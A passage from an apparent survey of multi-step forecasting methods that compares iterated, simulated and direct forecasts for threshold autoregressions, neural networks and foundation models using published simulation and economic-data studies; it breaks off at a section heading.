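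The survey's main criticism of one-shot forecasts is that they have difficulty representing the dependence between future values. This matters for the probability of a whole path, but it does not bias the mean, because a model that minimises squared error at each future date still targets the conditional mean at that date. However, many foundation models report quantiles, and the middle quantile is the median. When the distribution is skewed, the median can differ from the mean, so the forecaster has to average over the quantiles to approximate the mean.

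Feeding a single predicted patch back into the model is plug-in iteration and has the same bias as in a smaller network, although patches of 32 values require only one feedback step for every 32 periods. Feeding back random draws instead produces a simulation forecast, as in DeepAR, an earlier recurrent network. Drawing a patch requires a probability distribution for it, and *Accelerating Time Series Foundation Models with Speculative Decoding* (2025) notes that released models often define no probability density.

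Simulation also takes a lot of computation in these models, because each new patch requires a full pass through the network. A forecast of ten patches with 1,000 paths takes up to 10,000 passes, while a one-shot forecast takes one. Speculative decoding reduces the number of passes through the large model: a small model generates several patches, and the large model checks them in a single pass. *One Patch, Three Roles* instead trains a model's later outputs to match the iterated forecasts of an existing model rather than the actual future values. The new model needs fewer passes, but it also learns any bias in those forecasts.

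## Which method to choose, and the experiments that bear on it

Plug-in iteration ignores the noise, simulation depends on the one-step model, and direct fitting needs more data. The size of each problem depends on the process and the sample. Experiments on artificial data measure it best, because the researcher knows the true process and can generate as many series as needed.

### Threshold models with 200 observations

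Clements and Smith compared the methods on two-regime threshold autoregressions with the threshold at zero, no constants and innovations with a standard deviation of 0.5. For each pair of slopes, they generated 1,000 series of 210 observations, estimated the model and its threshold from the first 200, and forecast the last 10. For the simulation forecasts, they averaged 500 paths with normal draws. They also fitted a linear autoregression with one lag.

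The next table shows the five-step-ahead MSFE, divided by the MSFE of the simulation forecast, for five of the slope pairs. The innovations are normal.

| Slopes below and above zero | Bootstrap | Gaussian approximation | Plug-in | Direct | Linear model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6, −0.8 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.21 | 1.02 | 1.00 |
| −0.8, 0.6 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.19 | 1.05 | 1.00 |
| −0.6, 0.8 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.16 | 1.05 | 1.01 |
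| 0.6, 0.4 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.07 | 1.04 | 1.00 |
| −0.8, −0.6 | 1.01 | 1.00 | 1.05 | 1.04 | 1.00 |

Plug-in iteration does worst when the slopes have opposite signs. With slopes of 0.6 and −0.8, the expected next value is negative in both regimes, so the series averages roughly −0.3. The plug-in forecast goes to zero instead and remains biased at longer horizons.

The last column shows that the linear model's MSFE was 18% higher than the threshold model's at one step in the first row, but equal to it by five steps. A forecaster who had found the right nonlinear model but iterated it without noise would therefore have had a 21% higher MSFE at five steps than one who used the linear model.

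For direct forecasts, Clements and Smith fitted a new two-regime model, with its own threshold, at each horizon. These forecasts were mostly 2% to 5% worse than simulation at both two and five steps. A single difference of this size is weak evidence. If the mean squared difference between two forecasts is 4% of the forecast error variance, the difference between their MSFEs over 1,000 series has a standard error of about 1.3%. But direct forecasts were worse for all 11 slope pairs in the published results, which is unlikely to be chance.

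Simulation has an advantage in the experiment because the fitted model has the correct form, so there is no misspecification for direct fitting to avoid. *Forecasting from non-linear models in practice* (1994) suggests that fitting a new model for each horizon may be satisfactory, though it compared methods only at two steps. A loss of a few percent is consistent with that view, especially if the true form of the model is unknown.

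### Other innovation distributions

Clements and Smith repeated the experiment with uniform innovations and with strongly skewed ones, drawn from a chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom. The simulation forecasts still used normal draws, so they were based on the wrong distribution.

This mistake had little effect on forecast accuracy. With skewed innovations, the bootstrap rarely improved on normal draws by much more than 2%, and with uniform innovations it did not improve on them at all. The plug-in forecast remained much worse than simulation, by up to 24% with uniform innovations and up to 21% with skewed ones, so for these models including some noise matters far more than getting its shape right.

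The Gaussian approximation was less robust because its recursion for the forecast variance sometimes exploded, which ruined the mean forecasts at long horizons. With uniform innovations, this happened eight to ten steps ahead when one of the slopes was close to zero. With skewed innovations it happened sooner, and Clements and Smith left out the five-step result for 5 of the 11 slope pairs.

Adding constants to the two regimes hardly changed the ranking of simulation, the bootstrap and the Gaussian approximation, but it greatly changed the nonlinear model's advantage over the linear one. With slopes of −0.8 and 0.6 and constants of 0.5 below zero and −0.5 above it, the linear model's MSFE was 87% higher than the threshold model's at one step and 13% higher at two, and the two were equal at five. With slopes of −0.8 and −0.6 and the same constants, the linear model's MSFE was 14% higher at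 one step and 37% higher at five. In this second case the series switches regime almost every period, so its regime can be predicted further ahead.

### A network fitted to sunspot numbers

Neural networks are harder to estimate than threshold models with one lag, which have only a few parameters. Kock and Teräsvirta ran a small experiment with neural networks. They generated 100 series of 600 observations from a known network and then fitted networks to each series. Teräsvirta and two other researchers had earlier fitted the known network to the yearly number of sunspots. It has a linear part with four lags, plus two hidden units, which are S-shaped functions of past values.

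The two fitting methods, QuickNet and Autometrics, choose hidden units from a pool of 1,002 candidates with fixed weights, so only the output weights have to be estimated, as in an echo state network. QuickNet adds units one at a time, while Autometrics can also remove them. The pool contained the two true hidden units, but a forecaster with real data could not assume that it would.

The next table shows the RMSFE of each forecast divided by that of the true model.

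| Model and method | 1 year | 2 years | 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, ten lags, iterated | 1.33 | 1.34 | 1.35 |
| Linear, ten lags, direct | 1.33 | 1.34 | 1.31 |
| QuickNet, iterated | 1.17 | 1.24 | 180.8 |
| QuickNet, direct | 1.17 | 1.25 | 1.12 |
| Autometrics, iterated | 1.02 | 0.97 | 3.51 |
| Autometrics, direct | 1.02 | 1.19 | 1.13 |

At two years, the iterated Autometrics forecasts were clearly better than the direct ones. At five years, a few iterated forecasts from both networks exploded. Because RMSFE squares every error, a few huge errors are enough to produce these ratios. With one forecast per series, a single error of about 7,400 would account for the QuickNet figure and one of about 140 for the Autometrics figure. The true model's RMSFE was 4.1. The five-year ratios therefore show that some fitted networks were unstable, but they are weak evidence of how accurate iteration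 is when the network is stable.

The true conditional mean has the smallest expected squared error, so the estimated network beat the true model, with a ratio of 0.97, only by chance in a finite sample. Sampling noise also affected the one-step results, where the true model's RMSFE was 1.79 but should have equaled the innovations' standard deviation of 1.89. With 100 forecasts, a chance error of about 7% in this figure is normal.

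Much of this noise cancels in a ratio, because both models forecast the same outcomes. By a rough calculation, a two-year ratio of 0.97 is at least 2.3 standard errors below the expected value, so chance may not fully explain it. Another possibility is that the benchmark forecasts were not exact conditional means. Kock and Teräsvirta do not report how they treated future innovations when forecasting with the true model. If they set the innovations to zero, the benchmark was biased from the second year on.

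### Filters for implausible forecasts

Kock and Teräsvirta then applied a filter similar to the "insanity filter" of Swanson and White. If the forecast change over h years is outside the range of all h-year changes in the last 120 observations, the filter replaces the forecast with the last observation.

The filter hardly affected the two-year forecasts but reversed the ranking at five years.

| Model | Iterated, no filter | Direct, no filter | Iterated, filter | Direct, filter |
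|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, ten lags | 1.35 | 1.31 | 1.98 | 2.16 |
| QuickNet | 180.8 | 1.12 | 1.52 | 1.93 |
| Autometrics | 3.51 | 1.13 | 1.45 | 1.90 |

With the filter, iterated network forecasts had a lower RMSFE than direct ones, partly because the filter removed the explosive iterated forecasts and partly because it made the direct forecasts, which were not explosive, less accurate. The filter nearly tripled the MSFE of the direct QuickNet forecasts. Apart from the true model's forecasts, the most accurate five-year forecasts in the experiment were the two networks' unfiltered direct ones.

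The damage came from the replacement value. Sunspot numbers follow a cycle of about 11 years, so five years after a peak the series is near a trough, and the last observation is close to the worst possible forecast. If a stationary series has variance σ² and its correlation with its value h periods earlier is ρ, forecasting no change gives an expected squared error of

2(1 − ρ)σ²,

while forecasting the long-run mean gives σ². No change is better only if ρ exceeds 0.5. For a pure 11-year cycle, ρ is −0.96 at five years, and the no-change forecast has 3.9 times the squared error of the mean.

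The last observation is therefore a reasonable replacement forecast when the series moves slowly, as the unemployment rate does over a few months. The sample mean is usually safer for growth rates, which are less persistent. In the sunspot experiment, the linear model's forecast would probably have been a better replacement than the last observation, since its unfiltered RMSFE was only 1.31 to 1.35 times the true model's.

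Swanson and White described their filter as replacing insanity with ignorance, and Kock and Teräsvirta consider how to design a useful filter for cyclical series an open problem. Forecasters who use a filter should fix its rule in advance, report results with and without it, and count how often it replaces a forecast. If it replaces more than a few, either the model is unstable or the rule is too strict.

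### Iterated and direct forecasts of 170 US series

With real data nobody knows the true process, so the one-step model is always misspecified to some degree. Marcellino, Stock and Watson (2006), in *A comparison of direct and iterated multistep AR methods*, tested how much this matters for linear models. They used data from 1959 to 2002 to forecast 170 monthly US series 3, 6, 12 and 24 months ahead. For most series the forecasts start in 1979, and each uses only earlier data.

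Iterated forecasts were more accurate on average. When Marcellino and colleagues compared four iterated and four direct versions for each series, an iterated version had the lowest MSFE for 70% of the series at 3 months and 81% at 24 months. The average difference was small at short horizons but reached 5% to 10% at 24 months. At that horizon, the direct forecast's MSFE was at least 20% higher than the iterated forecast's for a tenth of the series, whichever rule they used to choose the number of lags.

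Prices, wages and money were an exception. The next table shows the average ratio of the direct to the iterated MSFE, so a figure below 1 favours direct forecasts.

| Series | Lags | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months | 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prices, wages and money (35) | 4 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Prices, wages and money (35) | 12 | 1.00 | 1.01 | 1.00 | 1.04 |
| All others (135) | 4 | 1.00 | 1.01 | 1.03 | 1.09 |
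| All others (135) | 12 | 1.01 | 1.01 | 1.03 | 1.11 |

The advantage of direct forecasts for prices and wages disappears when both models have 12 lags. Marcellino and colleagues attribute this to a large moving-average term in these series, whose estimated coefficient is above 0.9 in some cases. The best forecast then gives weight to observations from many months ago, which an autoregression with four lags leaves out.

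For forecasts of prices, wages and money 12 months ahead, improving the one-step model helped more than switching from iterated to direct forecasts. With four lags, the switch reduced the MSFE by 13% on average, while keeping iterated forecasts and using 12 lags reduced it by 20%. A model with a moving-average term, such as a VARMA, could represent the pattern captured by the 12 lags with fewer parameters.

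To check whether chance could explain the gains from direct forecasting, Marcellino and colleagues generated 200 artificial datasets in which the iterated model was correct. With four lags, direct forecasts of all 170 actual series had an average ratio of 0.99 at three months. None of the artificial datasets produced a ratio that low. The short-lag model is therefore almost certainly misspecified, but the resulting loss at three months is only about 1%, which is too small to affect the choice of method.

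### Later tests

McCracken and McGillicuddy (2017), in *An Empirical Investigation of Direct and Iterated Multistep Conditional Forecasts*, ran a similar comparison for forecasts that take the future path of another variable as given. A central bank uses such forecasts to estimate what inflation would be under a particular path of interest rates. For 2,000 pairs of US series over roughly the same period as the earlier study, iterated forecasts were again slightly better, mainly at long horizons. More recent data are more favourable to direct forecasts.

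Direct forecasts improved markedly when McCracken and McGillicuddy added data from 2003 to 2016, or when they used only data from the calmer period that began in 1984. With either change, direct forecasts were clearly better than iterated ones for prices, wages and money, but neither method had a clear advantage for real and financial series.

McCracken and McGillicuddy suggest that the change arose because the simpler direct models perform better when the data contain little predictive information. Misspecification does not explain it, because tests found less evidence of misspecification in the calmer period. The direct models in their study have one equation, while the iterated ones model every series jointly, so the comparison also reflects the number of parameters. The result does not automatically apply to ordinary forecasts, in which both methods can use the same predictors.

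*Forecasting in small open emerging economies Evidence from Thailand* (2025) reports that direct forecasts from Bayesian models that shrink their coefficients improved on a simple autoregression mainly at 6 and 12 months. The comparison does not isolate the effect of direct fitting, because the models also differ in their predictors and shrinkage. In the same study, an iterated dynamic factor model became more competitive at longer horizons.

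In simulations, Green and colleagues found that direct forecasts tend to do better when measurement errors are large, and iterated forecasts when shocks to the process are large. This agrees with the theory of Somalwar and colleagues.

### Shortcuts for the noise

Some forecasters correct for noise with a formula instead of simulating. *Forecasting Realized Volatility with Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) uses several iterated models of log volatility as benchmarks. If log volatility is normal with mean μ and variance s², the mean of volatility is exp(μ + s²/2), so converting the log forecast to a mean forecast of volatility requires adding s²/2 before exponentiating.

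The study applies this correction at every step in one model, using each corrected forecast as the input for the next. In two other models, it applies the correction once, at the end, using the variance of the one-step error.

To illustrate the errors from these shortcuts, suppose log volatility follows a first-order autoregression with a coefficient of 0.9 and innovations with a standard deviation of 0.3. Five steps ahead, the variance of the logarithm is 3.43 times the one-step variance, so the correct volatility forecast is 1.167 times exp(μ), where μ is the mean of the logarithm at that horizon. Feeding back corrected forecasts gives a factor of 1.202, which is 3% too high, because each later step uses the logarithm of the mean instead of the mean of the logarithm. Correcting once with the one-step variance gives 1.046, which is 10% too low. The models in the study have more complicated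 dynamics, so their errors will differ, but a forecaster can measure them by simulating from the same model.

### A procedure for choosing

These results suggest the following order of work:

1. Fit a linear model and the nonlinear one-step model, and check the residuals for autocorrelation and skewness.
2. Test whether the nonlinear model is stable when iterated.
3. Choose many past forecast dates. At each one, refit the model to the data available then and compute both plug-in and simulation forecasts.
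4. If the two are close relative to the typical forecast error, use plug-in iteration. Otherwise, use simulation.
5. Compute direct forecasts for the same dates. If they differ persistently from the simulation forecasts, look for a fault in the one-step model.
6. Compare the chosen method with the linear model on later dates that played no part in the choice.

A formal test of linearity can save work in the first step. Kock and Teräsvirta (2011), in *Forecasting Macroeconomic Variables using Neural Network Models*, point out that if the true process is linear, the data cannot identify the parameters of a network that also has a linear part. They therefore raise the option of fitting the network only when a test rejects linearity.

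The stability test depends on the model. In a network like the one for sunspots, the hidden units are bounded, so the linear part determines what happens far from the data. If that part is explosive on its own, an iterated forecast can explode too, even when the fitted values look normal. For an echo state network, whose state is bounded, the forecaster should instead check for false fixed points, as described earlier.

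For the fourth step, let d be the difference between the plug-in and simulation forecasts. If the simulation forecast is the true conditional mean, ignoring the noise adds the average of d² to the MSFE. If d is typically one tenth of the RMSFE, this adds only 1% to the MSFE, so plug-in iteration is adequate.

If the noise in y has a standard deviation of 1 and the present state is 0.5 in the recurrent unit from the earlier sections, the plug-in forecast differs from the conditional mean by 15% of the RMSFE at two steps and 30% at three. Ignoring the noise therefore adds 2% to the MSFE at two steps and 9% at three. Plug-in iteration may be acceptable at two steps but not at three.

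Comparing the two forecasts directly is more informative here than comparing their past errors. With 100 independent forecast dates, the estimated 2% difference in MSFE would have a standard error of about 3%, so the worse method could easily appear better. The difference d between the forecasts does not depend on the outcomes and can be computed almost exactly with enough simulated paths. But d measures only the effect of ignoring the noise, not whether the model is right.

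Direct forecasts supply that check, but they vary more from sample to sample, so some disagreement is normal. A simple test is to regress the errors of the simulation forecasts on the difference between the two forecasts:

y(t+h) − s(t) = a + b[g(t) − s(t)] + error,

where s(t) is the simulation forecast and g(t) the direct forecast. If a and b are both near zero, the direct forecast adds nothing useful. If b is near 1, the direct forecast contains information that the simulation misses, and if it is in between, a weighted average of the two may be best. The standard errors must allow for the overlap between forecast errors at neighbouring dates.

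When the direct forecast adds information, the first remedy is to improve the one-step model, for example with more lags or a better innovation distribution, and repeat the comparison. The price and wage series show how much this can improve the forecasts. If the two forecasts still disagree, the forecaster can use the direct one without knowing why they differ. McCracken and McGillicuddy's results show that direct forecasts can also be more accurate when tests find little wrong with the one-step model.

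| Condition | Preferred method | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| The model is linear and has enough lags | Exact iteration | Autocorrelated residuals |
| The noise is small or the model is nearly linear | Plug-in iteration | Plug-in and simulated means move apart as the horizon lengthens |
| The model is clearly nonlinear and its residuals are roughly normal | Simulation with normal draws | Skewed residuals |
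| The residuals are strongly skewed and numerous | Bootstrap | Autocorrelated residuals |
| Simulation is too slow and the noise is moderate and roughly normal | Gaussian approximation | A forecast variance that grows without limit |
| The one-step model omits something important and the sample is long | Direct forecast | Erratic jumps between neighbouring horizons |
| The fitted model is unstable when iterated | Direct forecast, or a new one-step model | A filter that replaces many forecasts |

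## Nonlinear forecasts against VARMA and factor forecasts on economic data

A nonlinear model may describe the economy better than a linear one, but its multi-step forecasts are usually approximate. To separate the sources of error, let m be the true conditional mean, m\* the mean under the best parameters the model could have, m̂ the mean under its estimated parameters, and f the forecast. Then

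f − m = (m\* − m) + (m̂ − m\*) + (f − m̂).

The three terms are model error, estimation error and approximation error. In a linear model f equals m̂, so there is no approximation error. A nonlinear model has to reduce model error enough to make up for its approximation error and its usually larger estimation error. The errors can also offset one another, because they are summed before the total is squared.

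### US GDP growth from 2008 to 2019

Ballarin and colleagues compared echo state networks with linear models on quarterly US GDP growth. Their data run from 1990 to the end of 2019, before the pandemic. The small data set has 9 monthly and daily predictors and the medium one has 33, including production, employment, prices and financial markets. All figures are the latest revised ones, not those forecasters had at the time.

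One training sample ends in 2007, which leaves 48 test quarters that include the financial crisis. The other ends in 2011 and leaves 32 calmer test quarters. Ballarin and colleagues kept the first parameter estimates, re-estimated them on all data to date (an expanding window), or re-estimated them on a window of constant length (a rolling window).

The linear benchmarks are the sample mean, a first-order autoregression of GDP growth and two dynamic factor models, with 5 factors for the small data set and 10 for the medium one. Factor model A combines data of different frequencies using fixed weights, while factor model B estimates the weights. The comparison also includes a mixed-data sampling (MIDAS) regression, which predicts GDP growth from many monthly and daily lags and uses a few parameters to set all their weights. It does not include a VARMA model.

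Two of the nonlinear models are single networks that process all the predictors together, one with 30 state variables and the other with 120. Each of the other two models is a pair of networks, one with 100 state variables for monthly data and one with 20 for daily data. Pair A responds strongly to its inputs, and pair B responds weakly.

The models also differ in how they produce multi-step forecasts. The networks use plug-in iteration in the closed loop described earlier, the factor models use exact linear iteration, and the MIDAS regression is refitted for each horizon, as in direct forecasting.

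The next table shows RMSFE relative to the sample mean for the small data set and a rolling window. The column headings give the last year of the first training sample and the horizon in quarters.

| Model | 2007, h=1 | h=2 | h=3 | h=4 | 2011, h=1 | h=2 | h=3 | h=4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregression | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 1.08 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| MIDAS | 0.93 | 1.44 | 1.64 | 1.99 | 1.05 | 1.30 | 1.31 | 1.67 |
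| Factor model A | 0.93 | 1.02 | 1.03 | 1.02 | 1.06 | 1.03 | 1.01 | 1.09 |
| Factor model B | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 1.05 | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 1.01 |
| Single network, 30 states | 0.71 | 1.32 | 1.69 | 1.97 | 0.92 | 1.79 | 2.36 | 2.48 |
| Single network, 120 states | 0.74 | 1.10 | 1.25 | 1.67 | 0.94 | 1.13 | 1.21 | 1.76 |
| Network pair A | 0.77 | 0.97 | 1.05 | 1.11 | 0.90 | 1.05 | 1.22 | 1.12 |
| Network pair B | 0.72 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.99 |

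For the medium data set, Ballarin and colleagues left out MIDAS because its many parameters make numerical optimisation unreliable. The autoregression's figures are the same as before.

| Model | 2007, h=1 | h=2 | h=3 | h=4 | 2011, h=1 | h=2 | h=3 | h=4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factor model A | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 1.11 | 0.98 | 0.93 | 1.04 |
| Factor model B | 0.93 | 1.12 | 1.23 | 1.41 | 0.88 | 1.00 | 1.02 | 1.10 |
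| Single network, 30 states | 0.87 | 1.27 | 1.53 | 1.65 | 1.19 | 2.27 | 3.27 | 3.58 |
| Single network, 120 states | 0.73 | 1.19 | 1.49 | 1.71 | 0.93 | 1.93 | 2.61 | 3.27 |
| Network pair A | 0.73 | 0.91 | 0.96 | 1.01 | 0.90 | 1.05 | 1.50 | 1.47 |
| Network pair B | 0.73 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.92 | 0.98 | 1.01 |

One quarter ahead, pair B had a lower RMSFE than the better of the two factor models in all 12 combinations of data set, training sample and estimation window. Two, three and four quarters ahead, it did so in 8, 5 and 11 of the 12 combinations, respectively. The 12 results at each horizon are far from independent because the combinations share most of their test quarters.

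The simple autoregression is harder to beat at longer horizons. Four quarters ahead, pair B's RMSFE was up to 13% lower than the autoregression's in the sample that starts with the crisis, but always within 3% of it in the later sample. Because large errors dominate the RMSFE, better forecasts of a few crisis quarters could account for much of the gain.

### How strong the evidence is

To compare all horizons on the same forecast dates, Ballarin and colleagues used only dates with outcomes available up to eight quarters later. That leaves at most 41 dates in the longer test sample and 25 in the shorter one. If the mean squared difference between two models' forecasts were 4% of the forecast error variance and the errors were independent, the difference between the models' MSFEs would have a standard error of about 6% of that variance with 41 dates and 8% with 25. Overlapping errors make the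 comparison even less precise.

Ballarin and colleagues also computed model confidence sets, a procedure that removes models with significantly larger errors until the remaining set contains the best model with a chosen probability. They tested all eight horizons together in eight cases, excluding expanding windows because the test is not valid for them. The 75% set, the stricter of the two they report, included pair B in seven cases, the autoregression in four, factor model B in three and factor model A in two.

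The test has limited power in samples this small. In one case the 75% set also included the single network with 120 states, although its RMSFE at four quarters was 2.4 times that of the sample mean.

The evidence is stronger one quarter ahead. With the medium data set and fixed parameters, pair B beat every other model in pairwise tests at the 10% level, though without a correction for multiple testing. With the small data set, the table in Ballarin and colleagues' paper shows their networks beating the sample mean at this horizon in all but two cases, although they write that the networks always do. In those two cases, with parameters fixed in 2011, the smaller single network's MSFE was 1.5% above the mean's and pair A's was 25% above it.

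### What the network results can and cannot explain

The single networks forecast well one quarter ahead and badly after that. With the medium data set and the earlier sample, the 120-state network's RMSFE was 27% below that of the sample mean at one quarter and 71% above it at four quarters. The output weights are the same at both horizons, so the deterioration comes from the closed loop.

Ballarin and colleagues attribute this to the loop's multiple stable points, described earlier. The single networks also update once for each six-day average of the daily data, so a four-quarter forecast takes 36 closed-loop updates, compared with 9 for the monthly network in each pair.

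At four quarters, the single networks had a higher RMSFE than the sample mean whenever their training data included the crisis. When the parameters were fixed at their 2007 values, all four nonlinear models had errors within 2% of the sample mean's at three and four quarters. The crisis data may have changed the estimated input equation enough to make the loop unstable. Ballarin and colleagues did not compute simulation forecasts, so it is unclear how much averaging over the noise would have helped.

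Pair B probably avoids the problem because it is almost linear. Its monthly and daily input matrices have norms of 0.25 and 0.01, compared with 1.5 and 0.5 in pair A. If the inputs are standardised, even a vector of 33 of them has a typical length of √33 ≈ 5.7, so the inputs to the monthly network's 100 tanh functions have a root mean square of at most 5.7 × 0.25/10 ≈ 0.14. At 0.14, tanh differs from a straight line by less than 1%. The difference reaches about 14% only when the inputs are five times their usual size.

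Plug-in iteration therefore reduces pair B's accuracy little in normal times, but pair B's success is also weak evidence that nonlinearity helps. Its advantage over the factor models may come from other features, such as the ridge penalty, a long memory for past inputs, or output weights fitted to GDP growth. Comparing it with a linear network that uses the same random matrices would show how much tanh contributes.

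### Threshold models of US output

Clements and Smith (1997), in *A Monte Carlo study of the forecasting performance of empirical SETAR models*, separate the sources of error more clearly. They treated a published threshold autoregression of US gross national product (GNP) growth as the true process, which removes model error. The model has five lags, and its coefficients depend on whether growth was positive two quarters earlier. They forecast by simulation with 500 paths, which keeps approximation error small.

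When the forecaster knew this model exactly, the MSFE of a linear autoregression with two lags was about 16% higher than the model's own at one quarter and 21% higher at two. At longer horizons the two models were equally accurate. In an earlier version of the experiment, summarised by Clements and Smith, the forecaster knew only the threshold and the delay before it takes effect, and having to estimate the coefficients and lag lengths reduced the gains to 1% and 5%. When the forecaster had to estimate everything, the linear model was clearly better, even though the threshold model had the correct form.

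Choosing the number of lags from the data especially hurt forecast accuracy. The fully estimated threshold model had a larger squared error than the linear model but was better at predicting recessions. It correctly predicted the low-growth regime two quarters ahead in nearly 25% of the cases in which it occurred, compared with less than 3% for the linear model.

A threshold model can keep part of its advantage over a linear model even when its parameters have to be estimated. In the same study, Clements and Smith simulated a threshold model of the yearly number of lynx trapped in Canada. The linear model's one-year MSFE was about 80% higher than the known threshold model's, and estimating the threshold model halved this gain. For sunspot numbers, estimation reduced the gain from 40% to 30%. The nonlinearity in the GNP model is weaker, so the same kind of estimation error is enough to cancel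 the gain.

### The threshold model in real time

The results with actual GNP data agree with the simulations. Tiao and Tsay had earlier found that a threshold model forecast US GNP slightly better than a linear autoregression. They re-estimated the threshold model's coefficients at each forecast date but chose its threshold, delay and lag lengths using the full sample, including quarters they were forecasting.

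Clements and Smith repeated the exercise with 60 forecast dates, a test period from 1973 to 1990 and simulation forecasts. With the full-sample choices, the threshold model's MSFE was up to nearly 10% lower than the linear model's, and the gain was largest four quarters ahead.

They then made every choice with the data available at each forecast date. The preferred model used growth three quarters earlier to determine the regime until 1979, and growth two quarters earlier from 1980. The gains at short horizons disappeared, and the threshold model's MSFE three quarters ahead was about 7% higher than the linear model's.

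The averages combine very different results for the two regimes. For forecasts made in the low-growth regime, the threshold model's MSFE was at least 10% lower than the linear model's at four and five quarters. For those made in the high-growth regime, it was substantially higher at every horizon below five quarters. Most quarters fall in the high-growth regime, so a linear model fitted to all the data is close to the right model there, and the threshold model mainly adds estimation error.

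A forecaster could use the threshold model only in the low-growth regime, since the regime is known at the forecast date. But Clements and Smith found this pattern after dividing the test data, so the rule would need testing on later recessions.

### When the cruder approximation wins

Clements and Smith ran a second test with data starting in 1960 and 12 forecast dates covering 1991 to 1994. The last three columns of the next table show MSFEs divided by the MSFE of the simulation forecast with normal draws.

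| Horizon, quarters | Linear, two lags | Bootstrap | Plug-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.10 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.01 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| 3 | 0.82 | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| 4 | 1.08 | 1.58 | 0.86 |
| 5 | 1.03 | 1.98 | 0.92 |

Some of these figures are doubtful. Clements and Smith also report the bias and variance of the forecast errors, which together determine the MSFE. Four quarters ahead, these imply ratios of 0.78 for the linear model and 0.89 for the bootstrap, rather than the reported 1.08 and 1.58. The plug-in column agrees with the biases and variances up to rounding.

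Plug-in iteration thus beat simulation at every horizon from two quarters on, and it appeared to be the best method at longer horizons in the earlier test period. In theory, simulation should be more accurate, but only when the model is correct. Let b be the simulation forecast minus the true mean, and d the plug-in forecast minus the simulation forecast. The squared distances from the true mean are b² for simulation and (b + d)² for plug-in iteration. Plug-in iteration is closer when d has the opposite sign to b and is less than twice as large in absolute value.

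Suppose, for example, that the innovations in the recurrent unit from the earlier sections have a standard deviation of 0.5, but the forecaster estimated it as 1 from a more volatile period. The true mean two steps ahead is 0.629. Simulation gives 0.521 because it includes too much noise. Plug-in iteration includes no noise and gives 0.683, an error half as large.

Something similar may have happened with GNP, since a model estimated on data from 1960 could overstate the noise in the calmer early 1990s. At five quarters, the simulation forecasts had an absolute bias of 0.12, compared with 0.02 for the plug-in forecasts. At four quarters, the biases were almost the same, and the plug-in forecasts did better because their errors varied less.

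Chance could also plausibly explain the gains in the table. With 12 independent forecasts, the calculation used for the GDP comparison gives a standard error of about 12%, roughly as large as the gains. If the gains are real, they depend on a fault in the fitted model, and correcting that fault could reverse the ranking.

### A correct model that loses at long horizons

Estimation error can also make a correct nonlinear model worse than a misspecified linear one. Kock and Teräsvirta describe a simulation by Lundbergh and Teräsvirta (2002), who generated a million observations from

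y(t) = −0.19 + 0.38/(1 + exp(−10y(t−1))) + 0.9y(t−1) + 0.4ε(t),

with standard normal ε. The series fluctuates around 1.9 or −1.9 for long periods and occasionally moves from one level to the other.

Lundbergh and Teräsvirta picked the 6,282 dates on which the series was moving quickly between levels, when a nonlinear model should have the greatest advantage. They fitted the correct model to the 1,000 observations up to each date and forecast the next 20 periods. For comparison, they fitted a first-order autoregression to the changes in the series, because standard tests usually failed to show that the series was stationary.

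The nonlinear model had the lower RMSFE when the parameters were known. When they were estimated, it lost this advantage at horizons beyond 13 periods, even though the samples were several times longer than most quarterly economic series. Kock and Teräsvirta suggest that the linear model did well because a model of changes in a series adapts quickly when the level of the series shifts.

Kock and Teräsvirta do not say how the nonlinear forecasts treated future noise. In this model, plug-in iteration leads to about 1.9 from a positive value and about −1.9 from a negative value, whereas the conditional mean tends to zero from either. The loss at long horizons could therefore include approximation error as well as estimation error.

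Averaging forecast errors over all dates may hide useful nonlinearity. The selected dates make up only 0.6% of the sample, so even a large improvement on them would hardly change the overall RMSFE. Kock and Teräsvirta cite a similar result for US unemployment, in which threshold and Markov-switching models outperformed a linear autoregression while unemployment was rising rapidly but not at other times.

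### Comparisons across many series

Studies of one series cannot show how often nonlinear models help, so in 1999 Stock and Watson compared 63 forecasting methods on 215 monthly US series. According to Kock and Teräsvirta, Stock and Watson used direct forecasts 1, 6 and 12 months ahead. The nonlinear methods were neural networks and smooth-transition autoregressions.

Individual nonlinear models did no better than linear ones. In one ranking of all 63 methods, the best neural network ranked about tenth, and the smooth-transition models usually ranked lower. The best linear models beat the neural networks at forecast horizons of 6 and 12 months.

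Combining the forecasts of all the nonlinear models worked much better. One month ahead, the combinations were among the five most accurate methods in more than half of cases, far more often than any other method. At 6 and 12 months ahead, the share fell to between 30% and 34%, about the same as for combinations of linear forecasts. Averaging reduces the effect of estimation error in the individual models, so the one-month result is consistent with useful nonlinearity that no single model estimates well.

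Marcellino (2002) also used direct forecasts, applying 58 models to 480 series from the twelve countries then in the euro area. No neural network or smooth-transition model was among the ten best overall, but for individual series, nonlinear models reached the top ten relatively more often than linear ones. The nonlinear models' forecasts were sometimes very good and sometimes very poor, and they did especially well for unemployment.

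Teräsvirta, van Dijk and Medeiros (2005) found more favourable results for nonlinear models with iterated forecasts of 47 monthly series from the G7 countries. They used a nonlinear model only when a test rejected linearity, and repeated the whole model selection every 12 months. Kock and Teräsvirta call the iterated forecasts recursive, a term that covers both plug-in iteration and simulation. The smooth-transition model was the most accurate overall at horizons of up to 12 months, ahead of both the linear autoregression and the neural network.

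The studies also differ in their data and in how they selected models, so their different results do not show that iteration suits nonlinear models better than direct fitting. In the 2005 study, carefully selected models forecast better than nonlinear models of a fixed form. This supports testing for nonlinearity before using a nonlinear model, as in the procedure set out earlier.

These studies compare models that mostly use a series' own past, so they provide little evidence on whether a nonlinear model would beat a factor model or a VARMA, both of which can also use other series.

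### Adding a nonlinear part to a linear forecast

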